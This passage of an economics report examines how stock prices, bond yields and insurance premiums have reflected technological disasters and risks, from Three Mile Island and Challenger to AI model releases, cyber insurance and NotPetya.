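Here α is the share's usual drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. If a utility's share has an α of zero and a β of 0.4, and it falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, the market accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the fall and the abnormal return is −4.2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days or weeks.

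Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, applied this method to 83 electric utilities. Five weeks after the accident of March 1979, the average utility had lost 4%, according to Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*. Utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity had lost 6.6%, and those running reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor that melted, had lost 6.9%. The last two groups overlap, but the small gap between them suggests that investors had marked down nuclear power in general more than one manufacturer's design.

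Hill and Schneeweis (1983) compared the monthly returns of 34 nuclear utilities with those of 30 others. *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy stocks* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) reports that the nuclear companies had statistically significant losses in the month of the accident and the month after, while the others' losses were not significant. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986) found that bond investors also demanded a higher risk premium on all electric utility bonds after the accident, and that the increase was much larger for utilities with reactors.

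Other researchers doubted that the effect lasted. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* (Linke and Zumwalt, 1980) found that nuclear utilities' shares fell quickly but, after six to eight weeks, went back to moving much as they had before relative to the rest. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for 60 weeks on either side of the accident and found no lasting movement in either group. The published version, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, warned that the cumulative returns used by Bowen and colleagues could mislead. Both sets of results can be right, since a fall that reverses within two months would show up over five weeks but not over sixty.

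The accident hit the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, much harder, and its share price halved. On the standard method, its abnormal losses added up to 122% after a year, which is possible because the figure is a sum of weekly returns. When Chen and colleagues allowed for a change in the share's riskiness, they found no significant abnormal loss. But the weekly swings in the price had grown fourfold, and with so much noise in one company's returns, their test could have missed a very large loss.

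Even here, investors needed more than a year to recognise the full cost. The company cut its dividend in May 1979 and warned of bankruptcy. The Energy Information Administration's *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* estimates that the accident cost the average nuclear utility 10% relative to a non-nuclear one. It also finds a second fall in the summer of 1980, after investors had realised that cleaning up after such an accident could cost over $1 billion and that insurance would not cover all of it. The accident cost the liability pools far less, and Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant loss for the shareholders of insurers in the American pool.

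### Four contractors on 28 January 1986

It was clear whose reactor had melted at Three Mile Island, but when the space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, nobody could say in public which part had failed. Morton Thiokol had made the booster rockets, Martin Marietta the external fuel tank, and Rockwell the shuttle and its main engines. Lockheed managed ground support.

Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, traced the four companies' shares through the day. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. At 11:52, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol until 12:44 because sellers far outnumbered buyers. The first Thiokol trade after the crash took place on Nasdaq at 12:36.

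| Change in share price | Thiokol | Martin Marietta | Rockwell | Lockheed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 to noon | halted | −3.2% | −5.8% | −5.8% |
| 11:30 to 12:36 | −6.0% | −8.1% | −1.8% | −4.8% |
| 11:30 to 1:00 | −7.7% | −6.7% | −4.3% | −4.8% |
| Whole day | −11.9% | −3.3% | −2.5% | −2.1% |

Thiokol's fall was more than six times the usual daily variation in its price. Delays to the shuttle programme cannot fully explain it. Thiokol got 18% of its sales from NASA and the others 9% to 12%, so Maloney and Mulherin calculate that delay alone should have lowered Thiokol's share price by about 4.5%. Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman showed that the rubber seals in Thiokol's boosters, the O-rings, lost their resilience in the cold. In June a presidential commission blamed the seals for the accident.

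Maloney and Mulherin conclude that investors identified the responsible firm within minutes, mainly because trading in Thiokol dried up while it continued in the other three stocks. Prices suggest that it took a little longer. At 12:36 the maker of the fuel tank had fallen further than Thiokol, which made the boosters, and Thiokol did not clearly have the largest loss until the afternoon. Investors were still about four months faster than the commission.

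How investors knew is unclear. Maloney and Mulherin found no large trading profits and could not trace the information to particular traders, but they show that the size of the fall was reasonable in hindsight. Thiokol's shareholders lost about $200 million that day. The company later gave up $10 million in fees, did $409 million of repairs at no profit, forgoing about $40 million, and withdrew from bidding for a contract that might have earned $150 million. It also paid $7 million to the astronauts' families. The total is $207 million, though the largest item is a guess about a contract the company might not have won. At the time, analysts at several brokers thought investors had overreacted.

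Investors also singled out the right company after the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. *The Shareholder Value Effect of System Overloads* (Bouzzine, 2021) finds that they had marked down shares in the utility FirstEnergy within two trading days, while the official investigation took almost eight months to name it. These two cases don't show how often investors identify the right company, because economists are more likely to study cases in which investors turned out to be right. Sometimes investors don't have to work out who was responsible. When an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, the company admitted the fault the same day.

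### The warnings that did not reach the share price

Assigning blame after an accident is easier than pricing the danger beforehand. After Challenger exploded, investors had only a few companies that might be at fault to consider and could expect an answer soon. To price the danger the day before, they would have had to know that the seals were weak, that the next morning would be cold and that NASA would launch anyway.

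NASA had expressed concern about the seals as early as 1982, and one of its analysts warned about them again in July 1985. Three months before the launch, Thiokol asked a meeting of automotive engineers for help with the problem. On the morning of the launch, its own engineers recommended a postponement. Yet Thiokol's shares had risen by an average of 0.21% a day over the previous three months, faster than those of the other three contractors. Maloney and Mulherin searched the financial press for signs that analysts knew about the O-ring problem and found none. On 27 January one publication carried a bullish report on Thiokol from the broker Kidder Peabody.

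Of the four dates, the first large loss and the first change in price fell on the same day, at least half a year after the warning. The early aviation underwriters had also waited for crashes. Nuclear insurers did better with their 1958 exclusions, but an insurer can exclude one risk and keep the customer, while an investor has to accept all of a company's risks or not invest.

Asbestos is harder to test with an event study, which needs a date on which the news arrived. The claims against Johns-Manville built up over nine years, from the *Borel* ruling in 1973 to the company's bankruptcy in 1982, so shareholders could have repriced the risk gradually.

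### Why a share price leaves out harm to outsiders

The owners of a limited company can lose only what they have invested. If a company does more damage than it is worth, its shares fall to zero and its lenders may lose money, but the victims, their insurers or the taxpayer bear the rest of the cost.

Suppose a company is worth $2 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $50 million a year. Shareholders can lose at most $2 billion, so their expected loss is $2 million a year. Even if investors know the odds exactly, the share price reflects at most 4% of the expected harm.

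Limited liability can even make a dangerous plan raise the share price. Suppose the same company has a project with a 90% chance of adding $1 billion to its value and a 10% chance of doing $20 billion of damage. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the project loses $1.1 billion on average. Shareholders gain $0.7 billion on average, because they collect the whole gain but lose at most $2 billion. Investors who understood the project perfectly would bid the shares up when the company announced it. (The same limit makes some AI developers judgment-proof.)

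Thiokol's shareholders lost far too little for the limit on their losses to matter, but less than 4% of the fall in share value corresponds to compensation for the dead. Most of the rest came from the expected loss of future government business. A company's share price can therefore fall sharply after an accident while reflecting little of the harm to other people.

Evidence from nuclear shares is mixed on whether investors price harm to the public. Within days of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, shares in American utilities fell 2.1% relative to the market, according to Aktar. Utilities already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost 5.6%, those building reactors lost 4.5%, and those with no nuclear involvement lost almost nothing. The number of people living within ten miles of a company's reactors made no significant difference. After Three Mile Island, however, companies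 with reactors near cities lost more. Investors may have feared that these companies would have to pay damages, but they may equally have feared that regulators would close the plants. In any case, the Price-Anderson liability cap protected the owners from the largest claims.

Politics also seems to have driven the reaction to Fukushima in 2011. An international index of nuclear companies fell 7.7% on the first trading day and 5.4% on the second, while an index of clean energy companies rose more than 4.5% on each day. Ferstl and colleagues found abnormal returns in Japan, France and Germany, whose government announced within three days that it would rethink nuclear power. They could not confirm any in the United States, where nuclear insurers also kept their premiums unchanged.

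### Why interest rates might carry the risk of a catastrophe

Extinction would do more harm than any company could pay for, so a company's share price cannot reflect the full cost. But the prospect of extinction might affect the price of government bonds, which depends on how much people value money in the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect AI either to transform the economy soon or to kill everyone.

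Their argument starts from a standard formula:

r = ρ + θg

r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future out of impatience, and g is the growth rate of consumption. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At θ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much values another dollar half as much. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge a higher rate. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect consumption to grow 2% a year, r is 3%. If they expect 10% growth, r is 11%.

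The yearly probability of death adds to ρ because repayment is worth nothing to a lender who has died. Suppose lenders want 3% on a one-year loan, then come to believe there is a 1% chance that everyone will die during the year. They now need 1.03 ÷ 0.99 = 1.040 dollars back for every dollar lent, or about 4% interest, so the 1% risk adds about one percentage point to the rate. Over thirty years, a 1% yearly risk adds up to a 26% chance of extinction.

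An investor who worried about a risk before others did could profit, even if the risk was the end of the world. If the yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rises from 3% to 4%, its price falls by about a quarter. Someone who had bet against the bond would gain as soon as other investors came to share the worry. The bet would fail if they never came to share it, or did so too late.

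Long-term real rates were low when Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in an online post. They concluded that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The formula cannot show which is true. It also assumes that growth moves interest rates, but earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and his co-authors respond with data from many countries in which medium-term real rates rise with growth expectations.

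### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in American government bond yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

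Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with chance in two ways. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years, and they separately kept the release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days. They also split the releases by whether the forecasting site Metaculus moved its expected date for general AI earlier or later. The table gives the probability of a movement that large if releases were unrelated to yields, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

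| Releases | Window around release | Random dates | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 trading days each side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 trading days each side | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

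The decline occurs mainly around releases that suggested faster progress. It begins 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often see models early. Leaving out any one release changes the result little, but leaving out certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved much differently around releases than around the random dates.

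The direction is the opposite of what the formula predicts if better AI makes people expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. With θ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. If the effects of thirty releases lasted and added up, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. Either decline would require investors to have started with a remarkably high estimate.

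The relative prices of two kinds of bond are also evidence against extinction risk as the sole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds would both become worthless if everyone died, so a change in the probability of extinction alone should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio moved at longer maturities, which suggests that investors were also revising their expectations of inflation.

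### Rival explanations from 2026

Several economists have since argued that yields can fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. In a model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate still falls to near zero. The people who hold safe bonds may not be those who get rich from AI, and those who expect to lose out would save more. Caballero points to a related effect in which the gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income. Kung and co-authors argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that growth can take different forms. If it mainly brings new goods, such as medicines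 that nobody can buy yet, people might save more to afford them.

High prices for AI shares are also unclear as a forecast. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written largely by AI agents, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against an AI boom that would take away their income. In the model, they pay more than the expected profits justify, as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the expected loss.

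Whether a model is open or closed may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extends the bond study and finds that yields fall around releases of models that companies keep to themselves and rise around releases of models that anyone can download. None of the rival explanations was designed to predict that difference.

In the Mercatus Center's podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Theory may not settle which way rates should move. In Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), they rise before transformative AI arrives. Low or rising bond yields therefore do not show whether investors think AI is safe.

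## Cyber insurance from the late 1990s: quick repricing and a risk that keeps changing

Cyber insurers have sometimes corrected a price about as fast as yearly renewals allow. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, drove up their claims in 2019 and 2020. They started raising prices in late 2020, and by 2022 claims were again less than half of premiums. Insurers were slower to discover that many ordinary property policies also covered computer attacks. A malicious program made this clear in June 2017, and insurers were still disputing a customer's claim for the damage six years later.

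Like aircraft claims, cyber claims are frequent and usually arrive soon after the event, so insurers should be able to learn how to price the risk. But criminals keep changing their methods, so a price that was right for one kind of attack can be wrong for the next.

### An attack priced like a fire

Insurers have sold cover specifically for computer risks since 1997, according to *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024). At first they disagreed about what the risk was. An executive at Chubb expected claims over what companies published online. Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to cover income a business lost when attackers flooded its website with traffic. A team at the broker Marsh designed a policy for downtime caused by hacking, fraud and viruses.

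Sagalow's team had no claims to work from, so it borrowed from fire insurance. It assumed that a customer could prove its lost income as it would after a fire, then asked technology executives how long an attack might last and how often one might happen. "And of course it was a complete guess," he said later. AIG reportedly sold about $100 million of this cover at a loss ratio of 11%. An insurer can usually afford a ratio of about 65%, so the guess seems to have been roughly six times too high. (A few quiet years prove less about a danger that can produce very large losses, as the nuclear pools knew.)

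Most claims were for stolen personal data. By 2007 more than half of American states required companies to tell people when they had lost their data, and large companies began to worry about lawsuits. They bought cover in towers, in which each insurer takes one slice of the loss. The retailer Target had managed to buy only $100 million of cover when thieves stole its customers' data in 2013. The next year, companies that could once have bought $300 million to $350 million of cover could often get only about $250 million. Insurers had therefore changed their terms within about a year of a large loss. They were still making good money in 2018, when the median loss ratio on American cyber policies was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance as a whole.

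### Prices copied from competitors

American states require insurance rates to be neither excessive nor inadequate, and insurers selling in the regulated market must file their prices with the state. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) read 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained its prices. Some insurers used published surveys of computer crime, while others relied on their underwriters' judgment, their competitors' rates or figures from another kind of insurance. One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another took its loss trend from ten years of fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pension plans, because it expected cyber claims to develop in a similar way.

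The filings included 69 different price lists. Nineteen used a flat rate that ignored the customer's size. One of these put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and its average cost at $49,800, which makes the expected loss $99.60. The insurer kept 35% of the premium, so it charged $99.60 ÷ 0.65 = $153. The method is standard, but the probability and cost estimates, which came from industry and academic reports, were weak.

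The other 50 lists multiplied a base rate, which depended on the customer's size, by a series of factors. In 39 of these lists, the factors included the customer's answers to questions about its security. In one Californian list, a retailer with revenue of $50 million to $100 million had a base rate of $5,225. A deductible of $25,000, the part of a loss that the customer bears, multiplied this by 0.95. The factors for a $1 million limit and for the retailer's industry were both 1, so the price was $4,964.

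Copying makes pricing errors harder to find. If four of five insurers copy the fifth's prices, the average of all five is only the fifth insurer's guess, and a customer who collects five quotes learns little more than from one.

### What the filed prices implied about losses

Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, tried to infer insurers' expected losses from their prices. They used 26 Californian price lists, filed between 2008 and 2018, to calculate 6,828 prices for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue, one for each combination of limit and deductible that an insurer offered.

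Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a statistical curve for the size of the retailer's yearly losses.
2. Calculate what the insurer would expect to pay at each limit and deductible.
3. Compare the results with the filed prices, assuming that a price equals the expected payment.
4. Adjust the curve until the gap is as small as possible.

They then averaged the 26 curves. For the retailer, the averaged curve implied an expected liability loss of $428,000 a year and a 2.3% chance of a loss between $100,000 and $10 million.

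The first figure is hard to believe, since the average base premium for this cover was about $7,200. Most of the difference comes from losses that no insurer on the list would have paid. The curve fitted to one price list allowed for losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, far more than such a retailer could pay, and including that list more than doubled the average. Dubin and Rothwell had the same trouble with nuclear premiums, because a price contains almost no information about losses above the policy's limit.

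The spread of prices is better evidence. Base premiums for cyber liability ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, and no single curve best fitted every insurer's prices. The insurers evidently disagreed about how common very large losses were. Only three had filed new prices for the same policy, and one of those waited nine years before cutting its price by more than 40%. Underwriters could adjust the price for each customer, so the prices customers paid may have changed before the filed prices did.

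### NotPetya and Merck's property insurers

Meanwhile, companies had bought property insurance against "all risks" of physical loss or damage, and some of these policies implicitly covered computer attacks.

On 27 June 2017 attackers released NotPetya through updates to a Ukrainian tax program. The malware encrypted the data on infected machines and displayed a ransom demand, and it reached at least 64 countries. It infected about 10,000 computers in 90 seconds at the drug company Merck, which used the program in Ukraine, and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023).

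Merck had 26 property policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. In August 2018, most of the insurers that later appealed refused to pay. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack, and the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents.

In December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled against the insurers, finding that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. He noted that cyber attacks had become common and that the insurers had left the wording virtually unchanged. The law firm DAC Beachcroft, in *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023), called the judgment "sparsely reasoned". In May 2023 an appeal court upheld it in a longer opinion, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). By then eight insurers were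 still contesting $699 million of cover.

These insurers argued that "hostile" means showing ill will, so the exclusion covers any harmful act by a government. The court replied that American judges read exclusions narrowly and that the insurer has to prove that one applies. Earlier cases supported this reading. One court let an insurer refuse a claim for a milk plant near Saigon that a military flare set on fire during the Vietnam War. Another made insurers pay for a Pan Am aircraft that hijackers took to the Middle East and blew up. The New Jersey judges did not decide whether Russia was responsible, and they declined to say which cyber attacks the exclusion might cover. Merck settled with the remaining insurers on confidential terms in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

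Merck's policies covered computer attacks more explicitly than the usual account suggests. They counted the corruption of computer data as physical damage, and they covered lost income when a malicious act stopped the company's equipment from working. The insurers had overlooked that a foreign state might cause such an attack, and that it might stop a global company's operations within minutes. The same policies excluded software that mishandled dates, a worry from the years around 2000. The insurers could likewise have named the danger they wanted to exclude, as the nuclear insurers did in 1958.

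### How regulators and Lloyd's ended the silence

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, wrote to them about silent cyber risk in November 2016, seven months before NotPetya. In July 2017 it told them to identify and manage the exposure, and in January 2019 it asked them for plans to reduce it. By that summer the issue had reached the courts, as Banham (2019) described in *Silent No More*, and brokers could expect questions from customers who had assumed they were covered.

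In July 2019, Lloyd's responded to the regulator's concern by requiring every policy to say whether it covered cyber losses, starting with property policies from January 2020. Insurers could include or exclude these losses, so some customers gained explicit cover and others had to buy a separate policy.

Ending silent coverage left open whether insurers had to pay for cyberattacks by states. The war exclusion in Merck's policies resembled those in many specialist cyber policies, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), so insurers that had charged for cyber risk could also have to pay for a state's attack. In August 2022, between the two Merck rulings, Lloyd's told its underwriters that from 31 March 2023 their stand-alone cyber policies had to exclude losses from war, and from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability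 to function or its security. Each policy also had to set out how insurer and customer would decide which state was responsible, and to specify whether it still covered computers outside the country under attack.

Under those terms, a company in Merck's position might still be able to claim, depending on how badly NotPetya had damaged Ukraine and what the policy said about computers elsewhere. The new wording refers explicitly to the danger, as the New Jersey courts wanted, but it also requires a finding about who was responsible, which those courts avoided making.

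### Ransomware, 2018 to 2022

Specialist cyber policies faced a harder test from 2018, when ransomware became their largest source of claims. Data thieves had mostly attacked large companies with many payment cards on file, but ransomware gangs could make money from almost any business that needed its computers, so small policyholders began to claim too.

The table's market figures come from *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024), which uses data that American insurers must report to the NAIC. The loss ratios of two large insurers come from Woods and Wolff. The premium per policy is total premiums divided by the number of policies.

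| Year | Stand-alone premiums | Premium per policy | Claims per 100 policies | Average insurer's loss ratio | Chubb | AIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.1 billion | $9,000 | 4.7 | 33% | 29% | 36% |
| 2019 | $1.3 billion | $8,000 | 6.2 | 27% | 28% | 55% |
| 2020 | $1.6 billion | $8,000 | 6.3 | 44% | 61% | 101% |
| 2021 | $3.1 billion | $12,000 | 5.2 | 55% | 77% | 131% |
| 2022 | $5.1 billion | $15,000 | 4.6 | 42% | 54% | 48% |

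Claims rose from 1.8 per 100 policies in 2015 to 6.2 in 2019, an early sign of trouble. But the claims were cheap and the 2019 loss ratio was the lowest in five years, so insurers had little reason to worry until ransoms grew. In a survey of brokers, more than half of clients saw their prices rise by 10% to 30% in late 2020, according to *Cyber Insurance*, a report by GAO, which audits American federal programmes. Insurers also cut their limits for hospitals and schools.

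The average premium per policy rose by about 80% between 2020 and 2022. This is only a rough measure of price, because the mix of customers changed and some got less cover for their money. Many insurers also began to require security measures. Loss ratios peaked in 2021 and fell in 2022, about two years after prices began to rise.

The terms of the policies helped insurers reprice quickly. Since 2016, more than 90% of stand-alone cyber policies have been claims-made, so an insurer that raised its price in 2021 charged the new price for nearly every claim that arrived during the new policy's term. Asbestos insurers could not do this because they had sold occurrence policies. Only about half of the cyber cover sold inside broader packages is claims-made.

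### A large record of the wrong crime

By 2020 insurers had plenty of claims data, though they often blame their errors on a lack of it. According to Eling and colleagues' figures, stand-alone policies produced about 1,200 claims in 2015, the first year of reporting, and more than 13,000 in total by the end of 2018. Under the 1,082-claim rule, the 2015 claims alone would have given the industry's record full credibility for claim frequency.

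No single insurer saw all of these claims, and estimating their average cost takes many more claims than estimating their frequency. The larger problem was that most past claims came from data thefts and the lawsuits that followed, so they were a poor guide to losses once criminals switched to ransomware, a more profitable use of the same break-ins. Bühlmann's warning about risks that follow a trend fits cyber crime well, but insurers can at least extrapolate a trend, and they could not have extrapolated this switch from earlier claims. Criminals also look for new weaknesses when old ones are fixed, whereas strengthening an aircraft wing does not change the physical hazards it faces.

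One insurer told researchers that ransomware losses in 2020 led it to overhaul its model, but that the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data". Longley-Cook's underwriters relied on judgement in a similar way in 1955. This may be the right approach, because an insurer that waits for credible data on a new kind of attack will be able to price it correctly only around the time criminals move on to another.

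### The price cuts since 2022

Cyber insurance prices began to fall soon after they had recovered. The American Academy of Actuaries dates the first decline to the last quarter of 2022. AM Best counts the first quarter of 2026 as the eighth straight quarter of cuts, which puts the start in the second quarter of 2024. Premiums fell by 2.3% in 2024, the first drop since the data began in 2015, according to AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report*. Premiums rose to $7.5 billion in 2025, but mainly because the insurer Beazley moved a block of business from abroad to the United States, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*.

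The loss ratio rose from 49% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, passing 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. Claims by third parties, such as customers who sue after a breach, were rising by 30%. These take longer to settle, so the 2025 loss ratio may turn out to be too low. AM Best's Christopher Graham said that the earlier surge had raised prices immediately, but that this time "pricing is still declining and even accelerating the decline", according to Reinsurance News.

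Others saw prices levelling off. Insurers and brokers quoted by Dyson (2026) said that American prices were close to flat in the first quarter of 2026 and still high enough to cover the risk. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* also found the cuts slowing. *Cyber insurance premiums dropped unexpectedly in 2025* reports that the broker Lockton's clients paid 11% less in 2025, with the steepest falls in the first half of the year. AM Best, however, found the steepest cuts in the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. The firms may disagree only because they survey different customers.

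### Learning or the underwriting cycle?

There is a fairly good case that insurers raised prices in 2021 because they had learned more about the risk, not because they were short of capital. Cyber policies made up about 0.6% of American property and casualty premiums that year, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023), so cyber losses can hardly have drained the industry's capital. The losses also came from one type of crime, and insurers changed the questions they asked applicants and their coverage limits as well as their prices.

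Insurers can be short of capital for cyber risk even when they have plenty overall. Eling and colleagues tested this with a 2017 US tax change that made it more expensive for insurers to reinsure with their own foreign affiliates. Cyber premiums then grew more slowly at the affected insurers than at others, by 14% in 2018, 30% in 2019 and 22% in 2020. The tax change had no significant effect on other kinds of insurance. Outside reinsurers also charged more to insurers with a larger share of cyber business. Insurers seem to have been willing to risk only a limited amount of their own money on cyber, and some of the price rise probably reflects that limit.

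A third possibility is that insurers were lucky. Woods and Wolff point out that loss ratios may have improved in 2022 because insurers had pushed customers into better security, or because the war in Ukraine disrupted ransomware gangs. The data are not enough to separate these two effects.

The price cuts since then look more like the cycle, but they are not yet clearly a mistake. A loss ratio of 53% is below the 65% allowed for in the flat-rate filing and the 66.5% for all American property and casualty insurance in 2025. If cyber prices were too high in 2022, competition should have lowered them. From 2015 to 2022, the median insurer selling stand-alone cyber cover collected $2.29 for each dollar of losses, compared with $1.09 in a similar line of liability insurance, so rivals had a lot of room to undercut.

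But part of that margin has to pay for a catastrophe that has not happened yet. If insurers can spend 65% of premiums on claims and ordinary claims take 53%, the remaining 12% of $7.5 billion in premiums is $900 million a year. A catastrophe that cost insurers $15 billion would use up nearly 17 years of that money. Whether the 2026 price is adequate therefore depends mostly on how likely such an event is, and eleven years of loss ratios provide very little evidence about that.

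### One failure, thousands of claims

Companies that have nothing else in common may run the same operating system or rent computers from the same cloud provider, so their claims can be correlated. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 5% chance of a claim, expects 500 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is 22, and the insurer will rarely see more than 550. If each pair of customers has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 690, which is larger than the expected number of claims. Most years will then have fewer than 500 claims, but an occasional year will have thousands. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) make the same comparison between correlated and uncorrelated losses in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*.

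Insurers have passed much of this risk to reinsurers, who were receiving 46% of cyber premiums by January 2021. That spreads a loss among more companies, but one attack can still affect all of them. Beazley has modelled several such events, including an attack through widely used software, a self-spreading virus and an attack on a single industry.

The closest thing to a real test came on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. CyberCube, which models cyber losses, estimated that the outage would cost cyber insurers $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of them. The loss ratio for American cyber insurance stayed below 50% that year.

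Insured losses were low partly because standard cyber policies usually pay only for outages of eight hours or more, so a company that recovered the same day had little to claim. The outage was also an accident, so nobody stole data or asked for a ransom, and the company that caused it began helping its customers fix it at once. Insurers learned that a very widespread failure could be cheap, much as nuclear insurers learned from Three Mile Island that a meltdown could be, but neither event is much evidence of how bad the worst case would be.

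In July 2026 AM Best kept its outlook for cyber insurance at "stable", partly because insurers were using AI more to choose customers, model their exposure and handle claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

Some analysts think private insurers cannot carry this risk alone. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued in *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2025) that insurers still cannot price cyber risk accurately, and proposed that the government reinsure them. American cyber insurers have sold policies for nearly thirty years without a government backstop, whereas the nuclear insurers got one within about a year of forming their pools.

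### Two sets of dates

Silent and affirmative coverage followed different courses, so each needs its own four dates. For affirmative coverage, the table follows ransomware.

| | Silent coverage in property policies | Affirmative coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | November 2016, the British regulator's letter | 2018, when ransomware became the main source of claims |
| First large loss | June 2017, NotPetya | 2020 |
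| First change in price or terms | 2019 to 2020, Lloyd's rule on property policies | Late 2020, higher prices and lower limits |
| First run of years in which premiums covered losses | Cannot be measured, because insurers charged no separate premium | 2022 to 2025 after ransomware, and most earlier years |

Insurers took about three years from the warning to change silent coverage and about two to reprice ransomware, compared with 67 years for asbestos. Silent coverage took longer partly because insurers had no figure that showed the error. Cyber underwriters could see their loss ratio rise, but property underwriters' cyber losses were mixed in with losses from fires and floods.

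Counting from 2016 may understate how long insurers took to correct silent coverage. They had already gone to court over data breach claims under policies not meant to cover them, so an attentive property underwriter could have seen the danger well before then.

Affirmative coverage, in the last row of the table, is unusual because it had adequate years both before and after its first large loss. The early profits attracted new insurers, which competed by asking customers fewer questions about their security and so knew less about them when ransomware gangs arrived.

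## Pandemic business interruption from 2003: an exclusion written before the loss

Cyber insurers have not yet faced an event that makes most of their customers claim at once. Property insurers faced one in 2020, when governments closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19. Although a pandemic is not a technology, the case shows how insurers treat a risk that they roughly understand but that strikes everyone at the same time. Most American policies excluded viruses, using wording from 2006, and American insurers paid very little. Some British insurers had sold clauses that covered the pandemic. They denied that the clauses applied until the UK Supreme Court ruled against them, and they have paid about £1.7 billion.

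### Lost income without a damaged building

When a fire destroys a restaurant's kitchen, the restaurant also loses the income it would have earned while builders replace it. Property insurance pays for the kitchen, and business-interruption insurance, an optional addition, pays for the lost income. If the restaurant normally earns $40,000 a month towards rent, wages and profit, and takes four months to reopen, it can claim $160,000.

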